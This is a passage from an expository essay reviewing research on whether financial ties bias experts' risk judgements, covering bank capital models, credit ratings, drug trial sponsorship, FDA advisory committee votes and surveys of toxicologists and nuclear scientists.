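House purchases and share sales are indirect evidence of what people believed about risk, but banks must also give their regulators numerical estimates of it. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. Capital is expensive to raise, and international rules that took effect in 2007 let large banks use their own models to help decide how much they needed. A lower estimate of the chance that a borrower would default meant that the bank had to hold less capital against the loan.

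Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to see whether banks estimated risk differently when the estimates determined how much capital they needed. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages because the regulator had to approve each model. For several years, a single bank could therefore have some loans whose estimated risk determined its capital and others whose estimated risk did not. Many companies also borrowed from more than one bank, so the researchers could compare two banks' estimates of the same company's chance of defaulting in the same year, when only one of the banks would save capital by making a low estimate.

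Estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. For a typical company, with a 0.38 percent chance of default, that would lower the estimate to between about 0.27 and 0.30 percent and reduce the required capital by roughly an eighth to a sixth. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues report that the banks' models put default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

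The banks seem to have known that their official estimates understated the risk. They charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, and the interest rates predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. Underestimates were also largest where they were most useful, such as at banks short of capital. This looks like strategic reporting, with the interest rate as a proxy for the bank's private estimate.

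The details complicate that reading. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate did not significantly change, so nobody seems to have systematically lowered the estimates for existing loans. But for loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. Once the models' estimates affected how much capital the bank had to hold, staff may have stopped recording doubts that were hard to prove, such as a bad impression of a borrower's management. Different people may also have set the interest rates and built the models, in which case the rates could reflect a risk that the modellers overlooked.

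The main objection to the comparison is that the banks did not choose at random which loans to move first, so those loans may have differed from the rest in ways the models missed. Comparing estimates for the same company deals with much of this problem, because a company's chance of defaulting in the next year does not depend on which bank estimates it. The result also holds after the researchers allow for differences between banks. Interest rates are weaker evidence, because a bank may charge more for reasons other than risk. The incentive in this study is the bank's saving on capital, not anyone's bonus, so the results show what employees do when a low estimate helps their employer.

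### Trading losses that came too often

A bad estimate of default risk takes months or years to show up, but a bank can check an estimate of trading risk against its results the next day. Banks estimate the risk of their trading with a figure called value at risk. A bank that reports a daily value at risk of $50 million, at the usual 99 percent level, is claiming that it will lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. With 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank whose estimates are accurate should lose more than its value at risk 0.63 times a quarter on average, however risky its trading is.

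Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these excess losses at large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, close to the target, but it hid big swings:

- From 2002 to 2006, the banks exceeded their figure 0.09 times a quarter.
- From 2007 to 2009, they exceeded it 1.52 times.
- From 2010 to 2013, they exceeded it 0.15 times.

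In calm years, then, the banks reported more risk than they turned out to face. In the crisis they reported much less.

Under the rules that Begley and colleagues describe, a bank's required capital starts at three times its ten-day value at risk, so lowering that figure from $100 million to $80 million cuts the requirement by $60 million. This reduction is most valuable to a bank that is short of capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the following quarter, about twice the average number for the whole sample. The researchers compared each bank with itself at other times and allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

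Begley and colleagues use a quirk in the penalties to address the possibility that some banks simply had bad models. A bank that failed to understand the mortgage market would lose money, run short of capital and keep being surprised by its losses, without anyone deliberately understating its risk. A bank with up to four excess losses in the past year faces no penalty. From the fifth onwards, regulators look more closely and may raise the multiplier to as much as four. A bank with four excess losses therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. In the next quarter, banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses as banks just under it.

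A model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth excess loss and the fifth, so the jump suggests that incentives play a role. This evidence is not conclusive, because bad days in financial markets tend to cluster, and a bank that has just had its fifth excess loss may be in the middle of a bad stretch. The researchers report that their main result on capital still holds after accounting for a bank's recent excess losses.

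Banks can report low risk without inventing numbers. Reported risk should rise when markets have been turbulent, but Begley and colleagues found that it rose less at banks with little capital. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks build their models, including the simulation method and how much past data they use, and found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. A competent modeller may be able to defend each choice, and Kunda's work suggests that people need such freedom to believe a convenient answer. The pattern across banks is strong evidence that a shortage of capital affects reported risk, but much weaker evidence that any particular modeller was lying.

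### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For much of the twentieth century, investors paid for these grades by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, which gave each agency a reason to please the companies it was judging.

Of the two largest agencies, Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a few years the same bond could carry one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated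 among bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds of lower quality, where S&P had most to gain from leniency.

Using Moody's as the benchmark controls for anything that made all bonds look safer in 1974, since that should have raised both agencies' ratings, but it does not control for changes that affected only S&P. For example, fees from issuers may have paid for more analysts or given S&P better access to companies' managers. Higher ratings are also not necessarily worse, because S&P may have been too strict before. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it does not obviously explain why the increase went to the bonds with the most money at stake.

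In 2000 Dun & Bradstreet, the parent company of Moody's, split it off as a separate, publicly traded company. Moody's managers could now own shares whose value depended almost entirely on the ratings business. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) compared Moody's ratings with S&P's, because S&P remained part of the publishing company McGraw-Hill. After the split, Moody's ratings became more generous relative to S&P's, both on ordinary company bonds and on structured products such as the mortgage securities central to the crisis.

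This comparison comes close to testing how equity affects people who judge risk. But it measures only the gap between the two agencies, which would also widen if S&P became stricter while Moody's stayed the same, and that is hard to correct for. Moody's also had shareholders to satisfy before 2000, because its parent, Dun & Bradstreet, was a listed company. After the change in 2000, Moody's results affected the share price more directly, but at the same time the market for mortgage securities was growing fast and competition for the work was intense.

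Both ratings studies examine fees and profits that went to the agency. Neither had records of how individual analysts invested their own savings, so the results don't show whether lenient ratings reflected analysts' sincere judgements, strategic reporting or selection.

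## Medicine: safety conclusions compared by who paid the authors

Medical articles name their authors, and many state which companies pay them. Researchers can therefore compare how experts with and without financial ties to a product's maker judged that product, often from the same evidence. They cannot do this with credit ratings, which appear under the agency's name, so outsiders cannot match a rating to the finances of the analyst who worked on it.

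Researchers usually choose a product whose safety or value is in dispute and collect the articles published about it over a set period. Two of them grade each article as favourable, neutral or critical. The graders should not know who paid the authors, since that could sway them. Someone else looks for the authors' financial ties by checking disclosure statements, reading their other papers or asking them. The researchers then check whether ties and conclusions are correlated. Other studies compare clinical trials by who funded them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s.

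These studies record what authors published, not what they privately believed, and they cannot rule out selection, because nobody assigned the ties at random.

### Blood pressure drugs, tobacco smoke and a diabetes drug

In 1995 several articles set off a fierce debate by questioning the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. Stelfox and colleagues (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, collected the English-language articles on the dispute from March 1995 to September 1996 and asked the authors about their finances. Of the authors who supported using the drugs, 96 percent had financial ties to a company that made them, compared with 60 percent of neutral authors and 37 percent of critics. But supporters were also more likely to have ties to any drug company (100 percent, against 67 percent of neutral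 authors and 43 percent of critics). Part of the pattern may therefore reflect ties to the industry in general rather than loyalty to one product.

The gap was far wider in research on passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. In 39 of them, the authors concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and people with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of concluding "not harmful" were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties as for those without.

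Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 percent of authors without ties found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91 percent of authors with ties found none, which makes them about nine times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times. The estimate is very imprecise, with the data consistent with any ratio from 16 to 477, but even a ratio of 16 is a large difference.

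Researchers have also disputed the safety of rosiglitazone, a drug for type 2 diabetes. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher for people taking it, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of its drug family. *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang, McCoy and colleagues, 2010) covers 202 articles that commented on this danger, by 180 lead authors. Two reviewers who could not see the authors' industry ties graded the articles. They classed 84 authors as neutral, and the table shows the ties of the rest.

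| Author's position | Authors | Tie to rosiglitazone's maker | Tie to a maker of its main rival | Tie to any drug company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not raise the risk of heart attack | 31 | 27 (87 percent) | 20 (65 percent) | 29 (94 percent) |
| Raises the risk | 65 | 13 (20 percent) | 14 (22 percent) | 18 (28 percent) |

In the same counts, 40 of the 96 authors who took a side had ties to the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline. Of those 40, 27 (68 percent) thought the drug did not cause heart attacks, compared with 4 of the 56 authors without such ties (7 percent). The other 13 authors with ties published the opposite view, even though it could hurt the company's sales.

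On 30 July 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a warning about heart risk to the drug's label. Before the warning, 8 of 27 articles (30 percent) were favourable, compared with 27 of 175 (15 percent) afterwards. Of the 27 favourable articles published afterwards, 24 had authors with ties to GlaxoSmithKline. The warning may have persuaded many undecided or sympathetic authors but had less effect on those with ties. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only eight favourable articles came before the warning.

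Only 108 of the 202 articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed contained a statement about conflicts of interest. Authors with ties wrote 90 of the articles, and for 21 of those, Wang and colleagues found the ties only in the authors' other papers or online. Three of those 21 articles stated that the authors had no conflicts. Researchers who rely on an article's own disclosures will count some paid authors as unpaid, which tends to make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

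The authors with ties may not have been wrong about rosiglitazone. In July 2007, a panel advising the FDA voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart trouble. But RECORD, a long trial that European regulators had asked for, found no increase in heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the trial's data at the FDA's request and confirmed the result. A reader who ignored every author with ties to GlaxoSmithKline would have found only four authors defending the drug on this point. In the passive smoking dispute, by contrast, ignoring the authors with industry ties would have helped a reader reach the correct conclusion, that passive smoking causes disease.

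### Experts may be funded because they are expert

Some doctors object to treating such gaps as evidence of bias. Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who writes for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued there in 2015 that expertise attracts funding because companies want advice from the people who know most about a disease. She said that a financial tie does not prove that someone is biased, and that treating every tie as suspect does harm of its own.

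The argument has some force against the rosiglitazone study. Wang and colleagues point out that endocrinologists, who treat diabetes, are more likely than cardiologists to have ties to the makers of diabetes drugs. Endocrinologists may also care more about a drug's effect on blood sugar, and cardiologists about its effect on the heart. Two honest specialists could then disagree about rosiglitazone because of their training, even if only the endocrinologist had ties to its maker, GlaxoSmithKline. Authors who already liked the drug may also have been more willing to work with the company. The researchers counted ties disclosed in anything an author published within two years of the article, so some ties may have begun after the author took a position.

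Expertise does not explain the passive smoking reviews nearly as well. Barnes and Bero had two assessors score the quality of each article without knowing who wrote it, and quality did not predict the conclusion. If authors with tobacco ties had known more, the better articles should have been more likely to find no harm. Tobacco companies may still have chosen to fund scientists who already doubted the danger.

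Ties to competitors are a better test of whether money affects judgement. Expertise in diabetes might make someone more favourable to diabetes drugs in general, but it should not make them prefer their own sponsor's drug. If money matters, people paid only by the makers of pioglitazone, the main rival to rosiglitazone, should be harder on rosiglitazone. Wang and colleagues could not check this properly because 82 percent of the authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers also had ties to GlaxoSmithKline. That overlap probably explains the odd finding that rosiglitazone's defenders often had ties to the makers of rival drugs.

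Researchers found 29 articles that strongly recommended pioglitazone over rosiglitazone, and authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers wrote 25 of them. This could reflect bias or sound medical judgement, since one trial had suggested that pioglitazone might protect the heart. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* compares trials of the two drugs and finds a pattern that the expertise argument does not predict. Results and conclusions tended to favour the sponsor's drug, and were less favourable to a drug when a competitor had sponsored the trial.

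### Results and conclusions in the pooled studies

A clinical trial produces results, such as how many patients improved, and the authors then write a conclusion about what the results mean. Money could affect the results, if a sponsor designs the trial so that its drug is likely to do well, or the conclusion, if the authors describe mediocre results favourably.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. They wrote the review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and their search ended in 2015. Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, did the same for documents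 in which experts interpret other people's research. They found 21 studies, which covered treatment guidelines, reports by committees that advise regulators, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarise a field without a systematic search.

The table gives risk ratios. If half of independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 percent of sponsored trials do. The confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably consistent with the data. If it includes 1, there may be no difference.

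| What sponsorship or ties went with | Risk ratio | 95 percent confidence interval | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: favourable results on benefit | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | No |
| Trials: favourable results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Yes |
| Trials: favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | No |
| Guidelines: favourable recommendation | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | Yes |
| Advisory committee reports: vote in favour | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | Yes |
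| Opinion pieces: favourable recommendation | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | Yes |
| Narrative reviews: favourable recommendation | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | Yes |
| The four kinds of document together | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | No |

The firm findings about trials concern how well products work, and the evidence is weakest on harm. Only four papers compared results on harm, and sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report reassuring results.

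Lundh and colleagues also checked whether each study's conclusion agreed with its own results. Sponsored studies showed agreement 0.83 times as often as independent ones (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If the two matched in 90 percent of independent studies, they would match in about 75 percent of sponsored ones. This finding comes from only six papers, but expertise doesn't easily explain it. Experts may get better results because they know which drugs are worth testing, but that knowledge is a poor reason to draw conclusions the results don't support.

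Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of the features that reviewers check, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A reader who dismissed every sponsored trial would therefore throw out some of the better-run ones. These results also mean that reviewers' usual checks don't capture whatever causes the gap.

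The results for guidelines and other documents are less certain. All four estimates link conflicts of interest to more favourable recommendations, but only the combined estimate rules out no effect, and Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine them after planning the study. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* says it is uncertain whether conflicts influence recommendations, and notes that the confidence interval for guidelines includes the possibility that conflicts make favourable recommendations less common.

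The critics' argument also applies here, because 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in more than their authors' finances. For example, some studies compared a guideline on one cancer drug with a guideline on another. If companies pay the specialists who work on the most promising drugs, those specialists will rightly recommend more drugs.

Opinion pieces showed the largest gap. Nejstgaard and colleagues estimate that a reader would find one extra favourable recommendation for every two or three opinion pieces written by authors with ties rather than by authors without them, and for about every nine guidelines. Authors have more freedom in editorials than in guidelines, so the difference fits Kunda's account. But the interval for opinion pieces is so wide that their true ratio might be no higher than the others.

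One study in the review looked at panel members' specialty rather than their ties to a company. Panels that included a radiologist recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as panels without one. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for the ratio (0.92 to 4.77) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Radiologists know more than most doctors about mammograms and often earn money from them, so it is hard to tell whether expertise or financial interest explains any difference.

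Newer studies have mostly repeated the basic comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-funded trials. When companies were the only funders, 92 percent of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent when there were other funders too. Trials become highly cited partly because the treatment worked, which would raise both figures. A 2026 review of spinal implants, *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, cites a study of 100 trials in leading orthopaedic journals. About 85 percent of the company-funded trials in that study had favourable results, a significantly higher share than among the other trials. Neither comparison shows whether the companies were biased or had picked better products to test.

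### Votes on new drugs

Authors can choose which drugs to write about, but members of an FDA advisory committee vote on whatever application is put to them, and everyone at a meeting answers the same question. The votes also inform the FDA's decisions. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021, and that in most disagreements the agency favoured approval and the advisers did not.

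Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link between committee members' finances and their votes. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) tested for a link again with far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review from members who also had ties to its competitors. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes 60 percent of members without ties vote in the company's favor.

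| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the company's favour | Could it be chance? | Illustrative share voting in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60 percent |
| Only to the company | 1.49 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) | 69 percent |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | Easily (p = 0.48) | 64 percent |
| On an advisory board for the company only | 4.97 | Very unlikely (p = 0.005) | 88 percent |

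Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that members who owned part of the company or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote in its favour if they had no ties to competitors. Members who took fees from both the company and its competitors were less likely to vote in the company's favour than members with no ties. The result for owners is one of the few in medicine that directly concern equity.

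This pattern weakens the argument that expertise explains the favourable votes. Several companies presumably hire the experts most in demand, so if knowledge produced those votes, members with many ties should have cast the most of them. Instead, they voted much like members with no ties. A person with one client may feel that they are on its side, as the advisers in the laboratory did. Someone paid by three rivals has no single side to take, and may have little to gain overall from any one decision.

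But the contrast between one tie and many is weaker than it looks. Working back from the published p-value gives a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for the odds ratio of members with ties to competitors. That range includes 1.49, so the two groups may not differ. Pham-Kanter also compared many kinds of tie, which makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. And selection could explain the advisory board result, since a company would tend to invite people who already think well of its drug.

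*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a later study of the same committees, gives the critics more support. Under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, conflicts had a consistent but weak link to votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. The reversal might come from ties to competitors, if the broader definition includes more of them. Whatever the cause, counting ties alone can give opposite results depending on which ties are counted. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than money did.

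*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) sets out a statistical model that separately estimates each committee member's skill and any bias towards companies that pay them or towards those companies' competitors. The idea is that skill should help a member tell good drugs from bad ones whoever makes them, while bias should appear only when a particular company has something to gain or lose.

The committees would lose a lot of knowledge if they excluded everyone with a financial tie. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* found such ties among 231 (58 percent) of the 397 people who led a sample of drug trials published in 2013. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a legal research centre, notes that people inside and outside the FDA have warned that strict limits on ties could make the agency's decisions worse. Pham-Kanter herself told Relias Media, a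 medical publisher, that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would lose some good along with the bad.

Companies can also be connected to a committee without paying its members. Drug companies fund many of the groups that campaign for patients, and these groups' members sometimes sit on the committees to represent patients or consumers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, set out to measure how common these ties are, and say the FDA has given less attention to them than to the scientists' conflicts of interest. Such a representative may own no shares and receive no fee, but could still show an affiliation effect.

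### The same drugs under different sponsors

Comparing committee members' votes on the same drug doesn't rule out other differences between the members. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the sponsor's effect by finding pairs of drugs that different funders had tested against each other. One pair was Effexor, an antidepressant that the drug company Wyeth introduced in 1993, and its competitor, Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were randomised, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

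Oostrom compared the results of 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics by who sponsored them. In trials that tested the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo and had a sponsor with an interest in paroxetine, 47 percent of patients on the drug improved enough to count as responding, compared with 31 percent on the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials of paroxetine against a placebo, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a difference of 2 points.

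Across all the drugs, sponsorship raised a drug's measured advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial, by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. A drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit when its maker was involved. These figures cover only effectiveness; Oostrom did not compare what the trials reported about side effects.

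The critics are partly right about earlier studies. Oostrom found that the drugs companies fund are more effective than those funded by governments and universities, which by itself would make sponsored trials look better, and that companies test their drugs against weaker competitors. Comparing trials of the same pair of drugs removes both problems, and when she did this, a large gap remained. The gap was larger still when she compared only company-funded trials, where Wyeth might pay for one trial and Eli Lilly for another. Both companies employ plenty of experts, so expertise does not explain why each company's drug tends to do better in the trials that company funds.

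Timing explains little of the gap. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug may win approval partly because of luck in its first trials. When Oostrom looked only at trials published after a drug's approval, the effect was 15 percent smaller.

Much of the gap seems to come from which trials get published. Suppose two antidepressants are equally good, and the maker of one runs 20 trials comparing them. Its drug comes out ahead in 10 by chance. If the company publishes all 10 of those but only 4 of the others, its drug will have won 10 of the 14 published trials, even if every researcher reported their results honestly and misjudged no patient.

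To estimate how much publication matters, Oostrom used 77 trials that had never appeared in a journal but whose results she could obtain. Good results made publication more likely for drugs with a sponsor, and much less so for drugs without one. She then estimated what would happen to the gap if the missing trials were put back:

- Adding each of the 77 trials once reduces the gap by 20 percent.
- Many more trials are probably missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom's data contained results for only 23 percent, or about one in four. If each unpublished trial she found stands for four, the gap shrinks by about 50 percent.
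- If every trial in her data, published or not, is one of four, and all the missing ones resemble the unpublished trials she found, the gap shrinks by about 90 percent.

The answer therefore depends heavily on trials that nobody outside the companies has seen, and Oostrom describes the calculation as rough, with large margins of error. Publication probably explains a substantial part of the gap. If it explains 90 percent, almost all of the distortion happens after the trials are finished, but if it explains only 20 percent, most of the distortion must come from something else, such as how the researchers chose patients or handled the data.

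Oostrom checked whether sponsored trials were designed differently from other trials of the same pair of drugs. Doses, trial length, the number of patients and how ill they were at the start hardly differed. Her best estimate is that design explains 4 percent of the gap, but the data are consistent with as much as 45 percent, and she could not observe some aspects of the trials, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

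The sponsorship effect was larger for drugs that went on to sell more. Companies may try harder, or hide more, when a bigger market is at stake, but Oostrom notes that impressive published results could also have caused the higher sales.

Trial registration provides some further evidence that selective publication contributes to the sponsorship effect. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Registration makes it easier to notice when a trial goes unpublished. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after 2005 than before, and there is weaker evidence that it was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Laws and habits around reporting results were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

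## Surveys of experts grouped by employer

Medical researchers mostly infer experts' views from their articles and votes. Surveys instead ask experts directly how dangerous something is, and the answers can then be compared by employer. Respondents have no client to please and usually gain nothing from a particular answer, so their answers are probably closer to their private estimates than a signed report would be. But experts aren't randomly assigned to employers, so differences between the groups may have existed before they were hired.

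In the late 1970s OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, proposed a standard way to decide which chemicals cause cancer. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, suspected that scientists' positions in the resulting dispute depended partly on where they worked, although the dispute looked purely scientific. Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (who measure and control workplace hazards) from companies, government agencies and universities in the New York and Cincinnati areas and in North Carolina.

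One question was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Eighty percent of industry scientists said yes, compared with 37 percent of government scientists. Most university scientists also said yes, and older ones were more likely to. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence either way, so scientists had the room for interpretation that Kunda thought motivated reasoning needs.

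The industry scientists' answers did not all favor their employers. Very few wanted weaker environmental rules, and 89 percent supported reducing cancer risks even if it raised prices. But 82 percent thought that events such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had led people to exaggerate the risks of technology, close to the 88 percent of corporate executives who said so in an earlier poll. Government and university scientists were more evenly divided.

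### Toxicologists and animal tests

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology for a study published in 1992. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise the results in *Intuitive Toxicology*, reporting that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. They call this an "affiliation bias", although a survey alone cannot show that affiliation caused the difference.

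*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports how members of the British Toxicology Society answered similar questions. The researchers sent the questionnaire to all 857 members in January 1994, and 312 completed it. The table shows how many in each group agreed with statements about animal tests.

| Statement | Respondents | Industry | Government | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
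| A substance that causes tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans | US occupational health scientists (Lynn) | 27 percent | 69 percent | 52 percent |
| If a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in humans | US toxicologists | 22 percent | 53 percent | 49 percent |
| The same statement | British toxicologists | 30 percent | 35 percent | 39 percent |
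| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | British toxicologists | 52 percent | 50 percent | 37 percent |

The gap on cancer was much smaller in Britain than in the United States. About 116 of the British respondents worked in industry and 82 in universities. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points between groups of that size.

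The last two rows of the table show that British toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when a test had found cancer. Neil and colleagues report the same reversal among the American toxicologists. One would expect this reversal if industry toxicologists trusted a method less when its results were bad for their employer.

There is also an explanation that doesn't involve bias. A test can be reliable when it finds a chemical safe and still produce many false positives, especially when researchers give animals very high doses. Of all the British toxicologists, 86 percent agreed that animal studies overestimate the cancer risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Those in industry had more experience of testing, so they may have seen more false positives.

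The British toxicologists also rated the health risk from 29 hazards, which helps to separate the effect of an employer's interests from that of a person's general outlook. If stakes or loyalty caused the gap between academics and industry toxicologists, it should be widest for the products that companies sell. For six hazards, the share who saw a moderate or high risk was more than 15 percentage points higher among academics than in industry. Three were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution in the workplace, where the companies had an obvious interest. The other three were alcohol, nuclear reactors and suntanning, and a toxicologist at a chemical company has no clear financial reason to play down the danger of suntanning.

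On pesticides in food, the academics differed by more than 15 points from government toxicologists, whose employers did not sell pesticides, but by less than that from industry toxicologists. These results suggest that people's general attitudes to danger influence where they work.

*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) surveyed 19 senior managers at one large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk in chemicals than members of the British Toxicology Society did. Their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government, but differed from those of academics. Nineteen people from one company cannot represent the industry's managers. The resemblance to government toxicologists also suggests that company pay alone does not explain the low estimates.

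### Scientists and nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compares the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and its waste. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues) describes what appears to be the same survey, sent to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, paid for the survey.

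The scientists rated four stages, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a five-point scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". About 25 percent thought permanent storage posed extreme risk or a lot of risk, compared with 56 percent of the general public in the same two states.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations and private research laboratories did. The split was therefore not simply between public and private employers. Colorado and New Mexico have large federal facilities that produce or use nuclear materials, so some of the federal scientists may have been judging their own employer's waste. An affiliation effect would produce this pattern, but so would selection, if physicists who worry about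 nuclear waste avoid jobs at nuclear laboratories.

### What the researchers could rule out

In the nuclear survey, the differences between employers remained when Barke and Jenkins-Smith took field of research into account, so discipline does not explain them. Life scientists did see more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers. Scientists in different disciplines learn different things about danger, and employers hire from different disciplines.

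Lynn found that the differences between employers also remained after allowing for age, sex, region, religion and family background. In the British survey, women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did, and they made up 38 percent of the academics but only 23 percent of the industry toxicologists. That difference in the share of women can explain only a small part of the largest gaps. Even if every woman and no man had called suntanning a moderate or high risk, the share of academics who did so would have been only 15 percentage points higher than the share of industry toxicologists.

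Politics is harder to rule out as an explanation. Of Lynn's industry scientists, 74 percent had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980. Lynn's counts for 75 people imply that 79 percent of Reagan voters believed in thresholds, compared with 50 percent of Carter voters. If only politics mattered, and everyone in industry had voted for Reagan and everyone in government for Carter, the gap between the two workplaces would have been about 30 points, but it was 43. This calculation is rough because the sample is so small, and a single vote is a crude measure of someone's politics. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology helped to predict how legislators saw the risks of nuclear waste, but not how scientists did.

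Adjusting for politics can also mislead. If working for a company makes people more conservative, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. But if conservatives are more likely to join companies in the first place, a researcher who doesn't adjust will attribute to the job some differences that existed before people were hired. A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether the politics or the job came first.

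Selection remains the main rival explanation because background questions cannot fully capture what toxicologists thought about chemicals before they took the job. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a follow-up in Canada, linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, but also to their sex and their general views about society. After the British survey, Slovic and colleagues concluded that identifying the causes would require further research designed for that purpose.

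### Following people who change employer

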